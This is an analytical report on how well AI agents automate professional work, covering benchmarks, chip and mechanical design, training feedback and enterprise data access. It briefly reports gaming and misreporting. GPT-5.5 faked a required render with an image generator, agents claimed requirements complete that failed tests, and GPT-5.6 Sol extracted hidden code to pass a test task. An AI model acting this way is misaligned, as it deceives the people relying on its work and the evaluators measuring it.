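Fable 5.2's scores on ORGWorld and GDPx, published within a week of each other, differed by a factor of more than four. Rankings also change between tests. Fable 5 scored two and a half times as high as GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, but GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on *Agents' Last Exam*. Some of this variation comes from subject matter, since a model that is good at animation may be mediocre at law. The software around a model also affects its score. On *Agents' Last Exam*, Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code and 20.4% in the code editor Cursor.

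The tests also differ in how much the agent must find out for itself. GDPval supplies the full context of each task in the prompt and leaves out work that depends on extensive unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or conversations with other people. Models performed worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. GDPval scores are therefore best read as results for work that someone has already prepared carefully.

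*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) offers some evidence that, at least in software, a lack of information is not the main reason agents fail. In it, an agent joins a simulated engineering organisation with 26 colleagues and receives only a brief handover. The agent has to work out what to build by asking people and reading workplace records, and hidden tests then check its program. When Xuan gave two models the complete requirements at the start, they passed about 16 percentage points more of the hidden tests but completed no more assignments.

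The agents mostly struggled to follow through. Claude Opus 5.5 took 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Agents failed to return to questions that a colleague had put off, and 31% of the requirements they reported as complete failed their tests. Context still matters, but a good briefing isn't enough for an agent that loses track of what it has learned.

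Some failures come from faulty files and formatting and have little to do with the substance of the work. In GDPval, GPT-5 lost to the professionals mainly because of formatting errors. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. A prompt telling it to convert its files to images and check the layout removed the squares, cut the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors to 64%, and raised the model's win rate by five percentage points. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, 17.6% of failed projects had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files. Such faults are among the easier to fix, so part of the improvement in later scores may reflect neater files more than better professional judgement.

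Graders also disagree with each other. In GDPval, two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, which suggests that many of the results were close. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement for the Remote Labor Index, but almost every project fails, and two graders who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

Replacing people with an AI judge can change the result far more. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that opened and inspected the files, and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. One project required a photorealistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 faked the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was malformed. To catch this,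 a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect its geometry, which is the kind of work that is hardest for agents.

### How 65% of the marks can mean no finished work

Three of the tests happened to produce almost the same partial score. The share of work that was good enough as a whole was very different:

| Test and model | Average partial score | Work that passed as a whole |
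|---|---|---|
| *Agents' Last Exam*, easiest group (GPT-5.5 in Codex) | 64.7% | 38.1% |
| SWE-CoWork (two leading models) | About 63% | Under 8% |
| Epoch AI's tasks (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | 65% | None |

An agent can average 65% in two extreme ways. It might do 65% of its tasks perfectly and get nothing right on the others, in which case an employer could hand over most of the work if it knew which tasks the agent could do. Or it might get 65% of the way through every task and finish none. Epoch's result is close to the second case. *Agents' Last Exam* falls in between, partly because of how it is marked. On many of its tasks, work that fails a set condition, such as that a cutting tool's path doesn't collide with anything, gets zero however good the rest is. A given average therefore requires high marks on more tasks.

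Acceptance is much harder to achieve than partial credit because the agent must meet every requirement. If it meets each of n requirements with probability q, independently of the others, it meets all of them with probability qⁿ. Suppose the insurer's quarterly memo on its tax payments contains 20 figures, all of which must match the ledger. The probability that they all match is q²⁰, compared with q¹⁰ for a shorter memo with ten figures.

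| Chance that each figure is right | All 10 right | All 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

An agent that improves from 65% to 90% accuracy on each figure has made great progress, but the finance manager would still have to correct seven out of eight long memos. Improving from 90% to 99% would raise the share of flawless memos from 12% to 82%. In practice, mistakes tend to cluster because one misread ledger can spoil several figures, so the share probably rises less steeply. By this formula, the easiest group of tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* would have a pass rate much lower than 38% if each task had even five independent requirements.

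Some requirements are also harder than others, so Hong and colleagues warn against reading 65% as 65% of the way to automation. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. If the missing 35% consists of the hard parts, a task could stay just below the bar for a long time.

Automation may therefore arrive in jumps. While an agent's work on a task falls short, it can save some effort, but a person has to find and fix each mistake, which may use up much of the saving. Once the work is reliably good enough, the employer can hand over the task. Hong and colleagues expect a larger economic effect as more tasks reach this point. In an earlier trial, in February, AI failed every task that the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried from his own job. By November the models had improved a great deal, but the number of tasks handed over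 had changed little apart from the charts.

The jumps should be easiest to see inside a single firm or team, where several recurring tasks of similar difficulty might reach the threshold within months of each other. Across the whole economy, they would partly average out. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which mixes hundreds of unrelated projects, rose rapidly over several models, from 2.5% to 4.2%, then 8.3% and 15.8%, although more than half of the increase came with Fable 5.

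How reliable an agent must be also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Epoch could start automating its charts when the model got them right most of the time, presumably because a bad chart is easy to notice and redo. The insurer would need to see a much better record before letting an agent change the tax rates on its bills.

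## Engineering chips, machines and buildings

AI agents now contribute to most stages of chip design, but checking their work takes longer and costs more as a design progresses. A firm that finds a mistake in a finished chip may have to change the design, pay the factory again and wait months for the next batch, whereas Epoch AI can redo a bad chart in minutes. Machines and buildings raise similar problems and depend even more on exact drawings and shapes.

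### Writing the circuit

Chip design begins with a specification of what the chip must do, how fast, and on how much power. Engineers turn this into register-transfer-level code, or RTL, which looks like software and describes what the circuit computes and stores in each clock cycle. Programs translate the RTL into logic gates. The layout stage sets the position of every gate and wire. Sending the finished layout to a factory is called tape-out.

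In two recent chip projects, people still supplied the specification, though it could be very short. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* reports that an agent system called Design Conductor turned 219 words into a complete layout for a small processor in 12 hours. The processor would barely keep pace with an entry-level Intel chip from 2011, and its developers had tested it only in simulation. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026) describes a more closely supervised project, in which a person set the goals and proposed the main features, while agents did the detailed design, wrote the RTL and tested it. The resulting processor did 12% more work per clock cycle than the better of two published open designs but used more than twice as much logic.

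Much of the difficulty in writing RTL comes from handling stored values. *AIChipBench* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) tested four leading coding agents on building circuits that run small language models. These circuits store values at each step and reuse them later, so a storage error can leave the current output correct but corrupt one several steps later. Depending on the agent, 48% to 61% of attempts produced a design that passed every test, including a hidden set. A full round of testing and synthesis (the translation into gates) took 162 minutes on one of the reference designs, so a 12-hour attempt had time for at most four.

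Even the designs that passed were often wrong. Wang and colleagues tested 69 of them with new inputs and conditions, such as slow memory, and 45 failed at least once. They still handled 96% of the individual test sequences correctly, which is why such faults are easy to miss. The agents' own visible tests caught only three of 48 circuits with known defects, while the full evaluation caught 43.

Agents did much better when they could see where the circuit first went wrong. On three of the tasks, they succeeded in 144 of 384 attempts when they saw only incorrect outputs, and in 295 of 384 when they also saw the first incorrect stored value. Agent time per accepted design fell from 13.4 hours to 6.5. Starting from a working circuit also helped. On four larger designs, agents succeeded in 58% of attempts to adapt an existing circuit and 34% of attempts to build one from little more than its interfaces.

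### OpenAI's work on AMD's processors

*Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's use of its models on commercial chips, both its own and AMD's. According to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), the models rewrote the RTL for important blocks of AMD's flagship graphics processor, which AMD had already optimised heavily. A combined measure of power, performance and area improved by up to 14%. AMD put some of the changes into a design that it recently sent for manufacture, and others into its production files for later versions. It also confirmed single-digit percentage gains on blocks of its next flagship CPU.

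AMD's decision to manufacture some of these changes is better evidence than a benchmark score. However, 14% is the best result on any block, not the gain for a whole processor. OpenAI equates the work to about a year of normal progress in under five months, which would be roughly two and a half times the usual pace. That is a large gain for one kind of work, but the whole processor won't necessarily arrive that much sooner. AMD's *Becoming a 10x Productivity Engineer* describes using agents for software, firmware and "aspects of chip design".

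Improving an existing block also suits AI well because the old block defines what the new one must do. When Wang and colleagues gave agents a correct circuit to speed up, more than a third of attempts produced no correct circuit. AMD can tolerate a failure rate like that because it needs only one good version from many attempts, provided its tests can identify it.

OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, runs trained models. From early 2025 the company used GPT-4o, now an old model, to redesign some of the arithmetic circuits. One new multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that the models' changes shrank the logic in the chip's two main computing units by about 13% and 10%, and it confirmed the improvements on the manufactured chip.

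Chip design and hardware design are two of the 11 fields in GDPx, the test that Kan and colleagues ran. The best model scored 19.3% overall, but that score also covers law, finance and biology, so it is a poor guide to how well a model designs chips.

### Checking before manufacture

Verification means checking, before manufacture, that a design does what its specification requires. According to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people in the industry, verification takes about half of project time and most projects run late.

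Chip designers need several kinds of test because none is both fast and complete. Synopsys (2026) supplied tools for three kinds for AMD's MI455X graphics processor. Simulation imitates the circuit on an ordinary computer, formal verification proves mathematically that it has certain properties, and emulation runs a copy of the design on special hardware. Some emulated models had up to 20 billion gates, which let engineers run long pieces of real software before the chip existed.

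The processor built by Itoh and Kadomoto's agents shows why the speed of testing matters. A standard test program ran for about 11 seconds on a programmable chip, which engineers can configure to behave like their design. Simulating the same program took 3.9 hours, more than a thousand times as long. Configuring the chip and running the program took 24.5 minutes in total.

The faster test also changed a design decision. Agents had modified how the processor predicts what it will need next, and the change looked like an improvement in a ten-round simulation. But over 8,000 rounds on the programmable chip, it made the processor 10% slower, because the processor got stuck in a slower state from round 238 onwards. The agent rejected the change more than three hours before the full simulation produced the same result.

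AI is already common in verification. However, Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that few firms have integrated it across the whole process, and that concerns about incorrect results persist as the tools become more autonomous. Such errors are particularly harmful in verification because they can let a fault through to the factory.

### Layout and tape-out

Layout depends on specialised commercial software, and knowing how to use it is a large part of the job. *OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with programs from Cadence and Synopsys. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 18.9% of the test by itself and 84.4% inside a system of five agents, which also supplied it with scripts and troubleshooting advice from senior engineers. Li and colleagues designed both the system and the test, and some of the gain may come from dividing the work among agents.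 Still, the improvement suggests that much of what the model lacked was practical know-how that people could write down.

In one test, AI systems scored well below an engineer at floorplanning, an early step in chip design that positions the largest blocks so that the remaining logic and wires will fit around them. The Nova-Silicon Team (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents for Industrial-Level Chip Floorplanning*, used a real industrial design in which 99 blocks fill 71% of an L-shaped area. An engineer's earlier layout scored 91.9 out of 100. Nova-Silicon's own specialised system averaged 58.0, and GPT-6 Astra, the best general model in the test, averaged 31.2. The company scored its own product on a single design, so the ranking of the AI systems needs confirmation elsewhere. The gap between the AI systems and the engineer is harder to dismiss, since even GPT-6 Astra's best attempt scored only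 65. GPT-6 Astra's runs each used an average of about 31 processor-hours of design software, and the evaluation stopped before the detailed wiring.

Agents haven't replaced this software. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens all offer agents, but *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) finds that these agents still depend on the older tools. A firm that wants to try a hundred layouts at once may therefore have to pay for more software licences as well as more AI.

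Secrecy makes the agents harder to train and test. Chipmakers keep their designs secret, and factories keep the rules for their newest processes secret, so public tests mostly use open designs. Design Conductor's processor used an academic imitation of a modern manufacturing process. Large chipmakers can use their own data, and Burt (2026) reports in *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* that Nvidia uses agents in its chip engineering.

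In *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), OpenAI credits AI with helping its team take the chip from initial design to tape-out in nine months. That figure is weak evidence of how much time AI saved. Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, notes that OpenAI and Broadcom disclosed few details. According to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), design work began in mid-2024, but the team did not use OpenAI's models until early 2025. If the nine months started in mid-2024, the team had AI for only the last part of them, and if they started later, they leave out some of the design work.

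### Machines and buildings

Mechanical engineers and architects use computer-aided design (CAD) programs, which store a part or building as exact geometry. An AI model can produce a convincing picture of a bracket whose bolt holes don't line up with anything, much as GPT-5.5 faked the bathroom picture in the Remote Labor Index.

Fable 5's 15.8% on that index is an average over all its categories, including animation and data analysis, so it is a poor measure of structural engineering ability. *Agents' Last Exam* comes closer to workshop conditions because it gives a score of zero to any cutting path that causes a collision, which a machinist would presumably also reject.

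Reading drawings is a more basic obstacle. A builder's drawings may contain thousands of dimensions and symbols, so an agent that misreads one in a thousand will still make several mistakes.

Tools can prevent some mistakes about shape. In the floorplanning study, when three models could only read and edit files, nine of their 12 layouts had blocks that overlapped or crossed the boundary. When the same models could query the design database and run the engineering software, none of their layouts had such errors, although one run failed to deliver a usable result. The surrounding agent software also differed, so access to tools may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the result suggests that an agent should measure a shape with software whenever it can, instead of judging it by eye or from a text file. This is harder when the agent has only a scan of an old paper drawing.

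Software can confirm that two parts fit together, but it is less reliable at predicting how a seal will wear, how a weld will crack after a million cycles or how the soil under a foundation will settle. These outcomes depend on friction, flaws and material properties that nobody has measured exactly, so engineers test samples and prototypes, often for weeks. A building rarely gets a full prototype, so some mistakes are discovered only on site. In many places, a licensed engineer must also sign the plans before work starts.

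### Faster design with the same prototypes

Suppose a manufacturer develops a new pump in three rounds. In each round, the engineers spend ten weeks on the design, and the workshop then takes eight weeks to build and test a prototype. The tests reveal faults, which the engineers fix in the next round. With n rounds and d weeks of design per round, the project takes n × (d + 8) weeks, or 54 in this case.

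A tenfold speedup in design from AI is an optimistic assumption, but vendors do make such claims. Design And Reuse's *Siemens EDA Says AI Can Cut Chip Design Time* gives a figure of "up to 10x".

| Case | Design per round | Prototypes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 weeks | 3 | 54 weeks |
| Design ten times faster | 1 week | 3 | 27 weeks |
| The same, with one prototype fewer | 1 week | 2 | 18 weeks |
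| The same, with two prototypes fewer | 1 week | 1 | 9 weeks |

Making design ten times faster only halves the length of the project. Another tenfold speedup, to about half a day per round, would save less than three weeks, while avoiding one prototype would save nine weeks.

Both the three rounds and the eight weeks could be reduced. Better simulation could find more of the faults before anyone cuts metal, and agents could prepare several variants for the workshop to build side by side. Itoh and Kadomoto made one kind of test almost ten times faster with a programmable chip, and Wang and colleagues halved the agent time per accepted design with more informative tests. If each pump prototype has the same chance s of passing, the average number of rounds is 1/s. Simulation would then have to raise that chance from a third to a half to save one round on average.

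Chipmakers have used simulation for decades, and they simulate their products more thoroughly than most industries do. Yet only 14% of projects achieved first-silicon success in 2024, meaning the first manufactured version worked as intended. Wilson Research Group's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) called this the lowest rate in two decades, and Siemens EDA found that the decline had continued in 2026. Simulators presumably improved over those years, but the chips also became more complex. Firms can use better simulation to build fewer prototypes or to attempt harder products, and chipmakers seem to have often used it to attempt harder products. A pump maker that keeps its product simple might save more time.

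## Why work that can be checked improves first

AI has improved fastest at work like the insurer's bug fix, where a refund is off by a cent and a computer can confirm within minutes that a repair worked. Nobody can confirm that quickly whether the insurer should rewrite its tax module. The difference matters because reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt the model makes.

### One round of training

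Suppose a developer uses the refund bug as a training task. The developer gives the model the bug report and a sealed-off copy of the billing code, and lets it try eight times. The attempts differ because the model chooses each step partly at random. After each attempt, a program recalculates 200 old refunds and gives one point if every amount is correct and zero otherwise.

Suppose two of the eight attempts pass. A common method then compares each score with the group's average, here 0.25. The passes are 0.75 above the average and the failures 0.25 below it. The training software adjusts the model to make the steps in passing attempts more likely and the steps in failed attempts less likely, though each failure has a smaller effect than each pass. The next round starts from the adjusted model, usually with different tasks. Because the score covers the whole attempt, a pointless detour in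 a passing attempt also becomes more likely, and correcting that takes many more attempts.

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. When the model's chance of success is p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is 99% when p is 50%, 8% when p is 1%, and under 1% when p is 0.1%. Developers therefore need tasks that are hard for the model but not hopeless, and they have to replace those tasks as the model improves.

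The practice environment must also resemble the real job. A model that trains only on small, tidy programs gets no practice at navigating the insurer's ageing system. The developer must be able to reset the environment and run many copies at once, which is easy with software but impossible with a real sales department.

The score must also be reliable, because training reinforces whatever earns points. Using the visible tests from Wang and colleagues' chip study as the training score would have rewarded 45 of the 48 defective circuits. Models can also find ways to earn points without solving the task as intended. METR (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer to a test task.

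### From minutes to years

Training rounds run one after another, so slow feedback limits how many a developer can complete. In a year, a developer can complete at most 8,760 rounds if each attempt and its test take an hour, but only one if the task is to forecast the next year's sales.

The forecast's score also depends heavily on luck. Suppose unforeseeable events typically move the insurer's annual sales by 10% in either direction. A good forecaster typically misjudges the foreseeable part by 3%, and a mediocre one by 6%. If all these errors are normally distributed, the good forecaster comes closer to the actual figure in only 56% of years. Counting who came closer would take about 180 forecasts to identify the better forecaster with 95% confidence.

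At a single insurer that would take 180 years. But a developer could collect forecasts from 180 firms and have the answer in one year, as long as a recession didn't hit them all together. Forecasts of past years can be checked immediately, though the model's training data may already include what happened. Training a model to forecast is therefore slow and expensive, but a developer with enough data could do it.

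The choice of architecture is harder to score. The insurer could build the tax module as a separate service or keep it inside the billing program, and the better choice depends on how much trouble each would cause over the next ten years. By then the staff, the tax laws and the workload will have changed, and nobody will have built the other version for comparison. To compare them sooner, a developer might have agents build both versions, make the same 50 changes to each, and count the hours and faults. That would make part of an architect's judgement checkable, but somebody would still have to guess which 50 changes the insurer will need.

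### Making practice material for office work

Office work rarely comes with tests, so someone has to write them. The benchmarks of professional assignments needed hundreds of experts, specialised data suppliers and dozens of simulated companies. Developers can make training tasks in the same ways, but training needs many more tasks than a benchmark does. Real firms' records would often be better material, but most are private.

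Suppose a developer wants 1,000 tasks on billing disputes, and an expert needs 16 hours to write each one, including its files and marking scheme. At $100 an hour, writing the tasks costs $1.6 million. If experts also spend an hour marking each of eight attempts per task, marking costs $800,000 every time the model goes through the set. Marking ten passes would cost $8 million, and training would have to wait for the markers each time.

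Developers therefore have a strong reason to automate the marking. An expert can write a rubric once, and another model can apply it to every attempt. For a reply to a billing dispute, the rubric might give points for stating the right amount, citing the right policy clause and explaining how to appeal. This is quick and cheap, but a reply could earn every point and still anger the customer.

A model can also judge the work as a whole, as the Center for AI Safety's judge did with freelance projects. That judge passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did, so people must have rejected most of the projects it passed. If it had been used to score work in training, most of its rewards would have gone to unacceptable work. It would probably also have become less accurate over time, because the model being trained would have had thousands of chances to learn what kinds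 of bad work the judge passes.

### METR's tests of judgement

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included judgement-heavy tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which is part of METR's job, and METR researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Still, METR rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two results are compatible if a design can be competent but not worth running.

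In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Experts can often agree on whether a particular objection to utilitarianism works, even though nobody can look up whether utilitarianism is true. METR (2026) had already used a dataset of this kind in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, published in September. That dataset comes from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) and contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, politics and AI safety. Experts rated each critique from zero to one on several qualities, including how central the point it attacked was and how much it weakened that point, and then gave it an overall score.

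One of the texts is an argument that supposedly derives a moral duty from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The hidden moral claim is in the second premise, and a critique that pointed this out received overall scores of 0.95, 1 and 1 from three experts. The objection in another critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought". That critique scored 0, 0 and 0.05, because the first premise only reports what somebody believes. Claude Opus 4 accepted the bad critique and rated its strength at 0.9. Cooper and colleagues consider this a typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion with little reasoning.

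The scoring method compares a model's ranking of critiques with an expert's. Each pair in the wrong order adds an error equal to the gap between the expert's two ratings, and the sum is divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose the expert gives three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. A model that swaps only the last two has an error of 0.1/3, or about 0.03, while one that reverses the whole order has an error of about 0.33. Ranking a terrible critique above a good one therefore adds much more error than swapping two of similar quality.

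In these 2025 experiments, models with greater general ability also judged arguments better, which suggests that some skill carries over from other work. But letting a model reason at length before answering didn't usually help, although it had brought rapid progress in coding and mathematics. The models are old now, so it would be useful to repeat the comparison with current ones.

The dataset also shows how much work it takes to score judgement. Rating a short critique took 5 to 15 minutes, so at that rate all 1,458 ratings would have taken between 120 and 365 hours. Even then, Cooper and colleagues warn that a model could score well for the wrong reasons. Critiques written by models were disproportionately weak, and the long ones the researchers wrote themselves were almost always strong. A model trained on these ratings might learn to recognise the researchers' writing style instead of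 good arguments.

METR has seen a similar contrast between skills within a single model. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested had solved. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. By November, METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but it limited that judgement to "verifiable tasks" and based it partly on information from Anthropic.

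This is decent evidence that judgement lags behind coding, but we can learn little from it about how fast judgement is improving. Faisal notes that METR has few judgement-heavy tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

### Where progress has sped up

Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checking how well they predicted the later part. The measures were Epoch's general index of AI capability, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, in which models write code to classify data. On all but WeirdML, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

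Epoch found that progress accelerated in programming and mathematics, but it had no measure devoted to judgement-heavy work, so it can't say whether progress accelerated there too. Developers also introduced reasoning models at about the same time as they increased reinforcement learning and inference compute, so Epoch can't say how much each contributed to the acceleration.

WeirdML is the exception, even though a computer can check its results too. Models get only five submissions and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on this kind of set-up. If so, an automatic check isn't enough to speed up progress, and developers also have to train on similar tasks. However, the WeirdML data includes only about a year from before reasoning models arrived, so Epoch may have missed a real acceleration.

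### Whether skill carries over

Someone who learns to debug programs also learns to read carefully, test one explanation at a time and notice odd results. These habits should also help with a billing dispute, and perhaps with a pricing decision. If AI models transfer such habits from code to other work, more training on code will improve their office work, even on tasks that nobody can score.

Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that AI is also improving at work that is hard to check, and that people confuse being worse at a task with improving slowly at it. Todd expects AI to be only a couple of years behind on such work. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match experts at judging philosophical arguments in the first half of 2028. On a test of realistic legal work from the company Harvey, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, but GPT-6.2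 completed about 16% by November. Todd also cites a test of research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, on which progress sped up around the start of 2026.

These figures are strong evidence that AI is improving at more than code and mathematics. They are weaker evidence that gains in one kind of work carry over to others, because each comes from a field where someone has found a way to score the work. The test of research taste measures how little computing power a model's experiments need to reach a given result, which a computer can check. Developers could have trained models on similar tasks, and new legal practice material could have raised the legal scores. Some of Todd's other evidence, such as the estimate that partly AI-written books bring in about 10% of book revenue, concerns sales, so it measures use more than skill.

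The opposing view is that each field needs its own feedback. A model that practises on complete, well-written requests gets little practice at working out what a client wants, however many it completes. Mollick's trouble with the Auden course fits this view, since Fable 5.2 noticed none of its faults unprompted. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended tasks.

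Todd thinks the need for feedback will delay progress but not stop it, because verifiability is a matter of degree and the usual training methods still work on slower tasks. The sales forecast supports this up to a point, since collecting results from more firms can make up for how slowly they arrive. But the cost of collecting feedback could determine which fields improve soon. Todd also accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. Engineers need something close to the first two when deciding what to build.

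One way to compare the two views is to track the gap between tests and ordinary work. Naam found a 33-fold gap between the horizons extrapolated from METR's chart and those on OpenAI's internal work. That is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's November pace. If skill carries over fully, horizons on the internal work should grow at the same pace and stay 18 months behind, but if they grow more slowly, the gap will widen.

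| Doubling time on internal work | Gap a year later | Delay a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (same as on METR's tasks) | 33 times | 18 months |
| 7 months | About 100 times | 24 months |

Naam says the gap has been widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. This favours the view that each field needs its own feedback, but four months is a short time, and staff may have given the models harder work as they improved.

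An AI developer could run a cleaner test by training two copies of a model with the same amount of computing power, one on code and mathematics alone and the other with some practice in a field such as insurance pricing. Experienced pricing managers would then judge both copies' work without knowing which was which. If the copy without pricing practice did nearly as well, that would show that skill in code and mathematics carries over to pricing.

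Outsiders can look at timing instead. If a field's scores hardly move until developers buy training tasks for it, then jump soon after, feedback from that field probably caused most of the improvement. The insurer could also run a small test. It could keep 30 past pricing decisions private, have its managers mark each new model's advice on them, and see whether the marks rise along with the coding scores.

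## Access to company data and systems

Even an agent with excellent judgement can't settle a billing dispute without access to the contract. Suppose a haulage firm with 40 trucks, one of the insurer's customers, refuses to pay an invoice for $52,000. The firm says a sales manager promised it 10% off, so it owes only $46,800. The agent has to find the contract, the order history (the trucks added to and dropped from the policy) and the email with the promise, and it needs permission to read each of them. If the records conflict, it has to decide which to trust. Then it has to correct the accounts. An experienced clerk might do all this in an hour, mostly because they know where to look and whom to ask.

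### One disputed invoice

An agent that needs a signed contract starts by searching for it. A typical search tool splits every document into short passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns the passages closest to the query. This works well even when a passage is worded differently from the query, but it is bad at telling near-copies apart. An early draft, last year's contract and the signed version have almost the same text, so the tool may rank the wrong one first. If somebody has labelled each file with its date and status, the agent can filter out the drafts.

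The order history is in the ageing billing system. If that system has an application programming interface (API), through which other programs can request data, the agent can request the exact records it needs. Otherwise, it can use the same screens a clerk uses, reading screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes. Screen control works with almost any older software, but it is slow, and an unexpected pop-up window can disrupt it.

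An AI agent at an insurer may need an email from the sales manager's mailbox, which also contains salary discussions and other customers' business. The insurer could let the agent use a clerk's login, but then the agent could open everything the clerk can, and the logs wouldn't show whether the agent or the clerk took an action. It is safer to give each agent its own credentials, limited to the records its job requires.

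Suppose an insurer's AI agent finds three records about a discount, and they disagree. The contract allows discounts only by signed amendment, a sales manager promised 10% by email, and last year's invoices show 5%. More searching won't settle whether the sales manager had the authority to promise 10%. The insurer can make a rule that a signed amendment outranks an email, but someone has to choose that rule, and some cases will still need a manager to decide.

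Finally, the agent has to write to the accounting system, where a mistake moves money. Suppose it issues a credit of $5,200, the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, and it tries again. The customer may now have $10,400 in credit. The usual precaution is to give each credit a unique reference, so the accounting system rejects the repeat.

When the haulage firm disputes another invoice in March, the agent will have no record of this unless its software saved notes. Memory tools store such notes and load the relevant ones in later sessions. But a note about a 10% discount becomes wrong when the deal expires, so it needs a source and an end date. It also needs the same access restrictions as the mailbox it came from, or the agent could reveal something confidential to a clerk who isn't allowed to see it.

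### Connectors

If the insurer had five agents and 20 systems, it would need 100 separate links to connect every agent to every system. With a common standard, each agent and each system would need only one adapter, or 25 in all. The leading standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*. The owner of a system runs a program called an MCP server, which publishes a list of tools, such as "find invoice" or "issue credit", and the inputs each one needs. The agent picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the server carries out the request and returns the result.

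Use of the MCP standard is growing fast. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' MCP tool calls more than doubled in August 2026, to 98 times their January level. The count doesn't distinguish a calendar lookup from a completed invoice dispute, so it shows that connecting agents to tools has become common but doesn't measure how much work they finish.

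Tool design also matters. *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026), from ASUG, an association of customers of the German business software company SAP, explains that a raw API response can contain so many irrelevant fields that a model becomes more likely to invent things. Agents that know too little about a system also tend to guess, so they send many more requests. In some products, SAP had to slow certain customers' traffic to protect the service for others.

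### Four kinds of missing data

The agent could fail to find the promised discount for very different reasons:

| Kind of missing data | In the invoice dispute | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded | The sales manager agreed the discount by phone | Somebody who remembers the call |
| Recorded but disorganised | The promise is in one of 300 emails, under the name of a parent company | Better search, or a more patient reader |
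| Barred by permission or privacy rules | The mailbox also holds injured drivers' medical details | Approval, or a way to separate the relevant emails |
| Withheld by a software vendor | The records are in rented software whose maker restricts outside agents | A new contract, a fee, or the vendor's own agent |

The clearest description of unrecorded knowledge comes from a conference talk by Jess Grogan-Avignon and Jack Wang, who deploy AI at large companies. In AI Engineer's *Enterprise Agents Need an Operating System That Can Keep Up* (2026), Wang contrasts "transactional memory", such as customer records and written procedures, with "living memory", which includes the odd cases and corrections that come from customers' use of a product. A firm has living memory only if it captures these cases and corrections as they occur.

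Toyota had data on its vehicles that was hard to reach. According to Deloitte, finding out when a vehicle would arrive at a dealership used to involve 50 to 100 mainframe screens and a lot of work by supply chain staff. An agent now tracks vehicles from before manufacture to delivery, and nobody has to use the mainframe. In a 2025 Deloitte survey, 48% of organisations named the searchability of their data as a challenge for AI automation.

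There is less evidence on data that AI is barred from using. SAP's finance chief, Dominik Asam, told Reuters in October 2026 that clients regularly ask whether a model could send their data somewhere it shouldn't go (EconoTimes, *SAP Clients Weigh AI Model Origins as Governance Questions Grow*, 2026). This shows that buyers worry about the problem, but not how often it stops a project. Data protection law also sets limits that a firm can't waive on its own.

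### Vendors that restrict access

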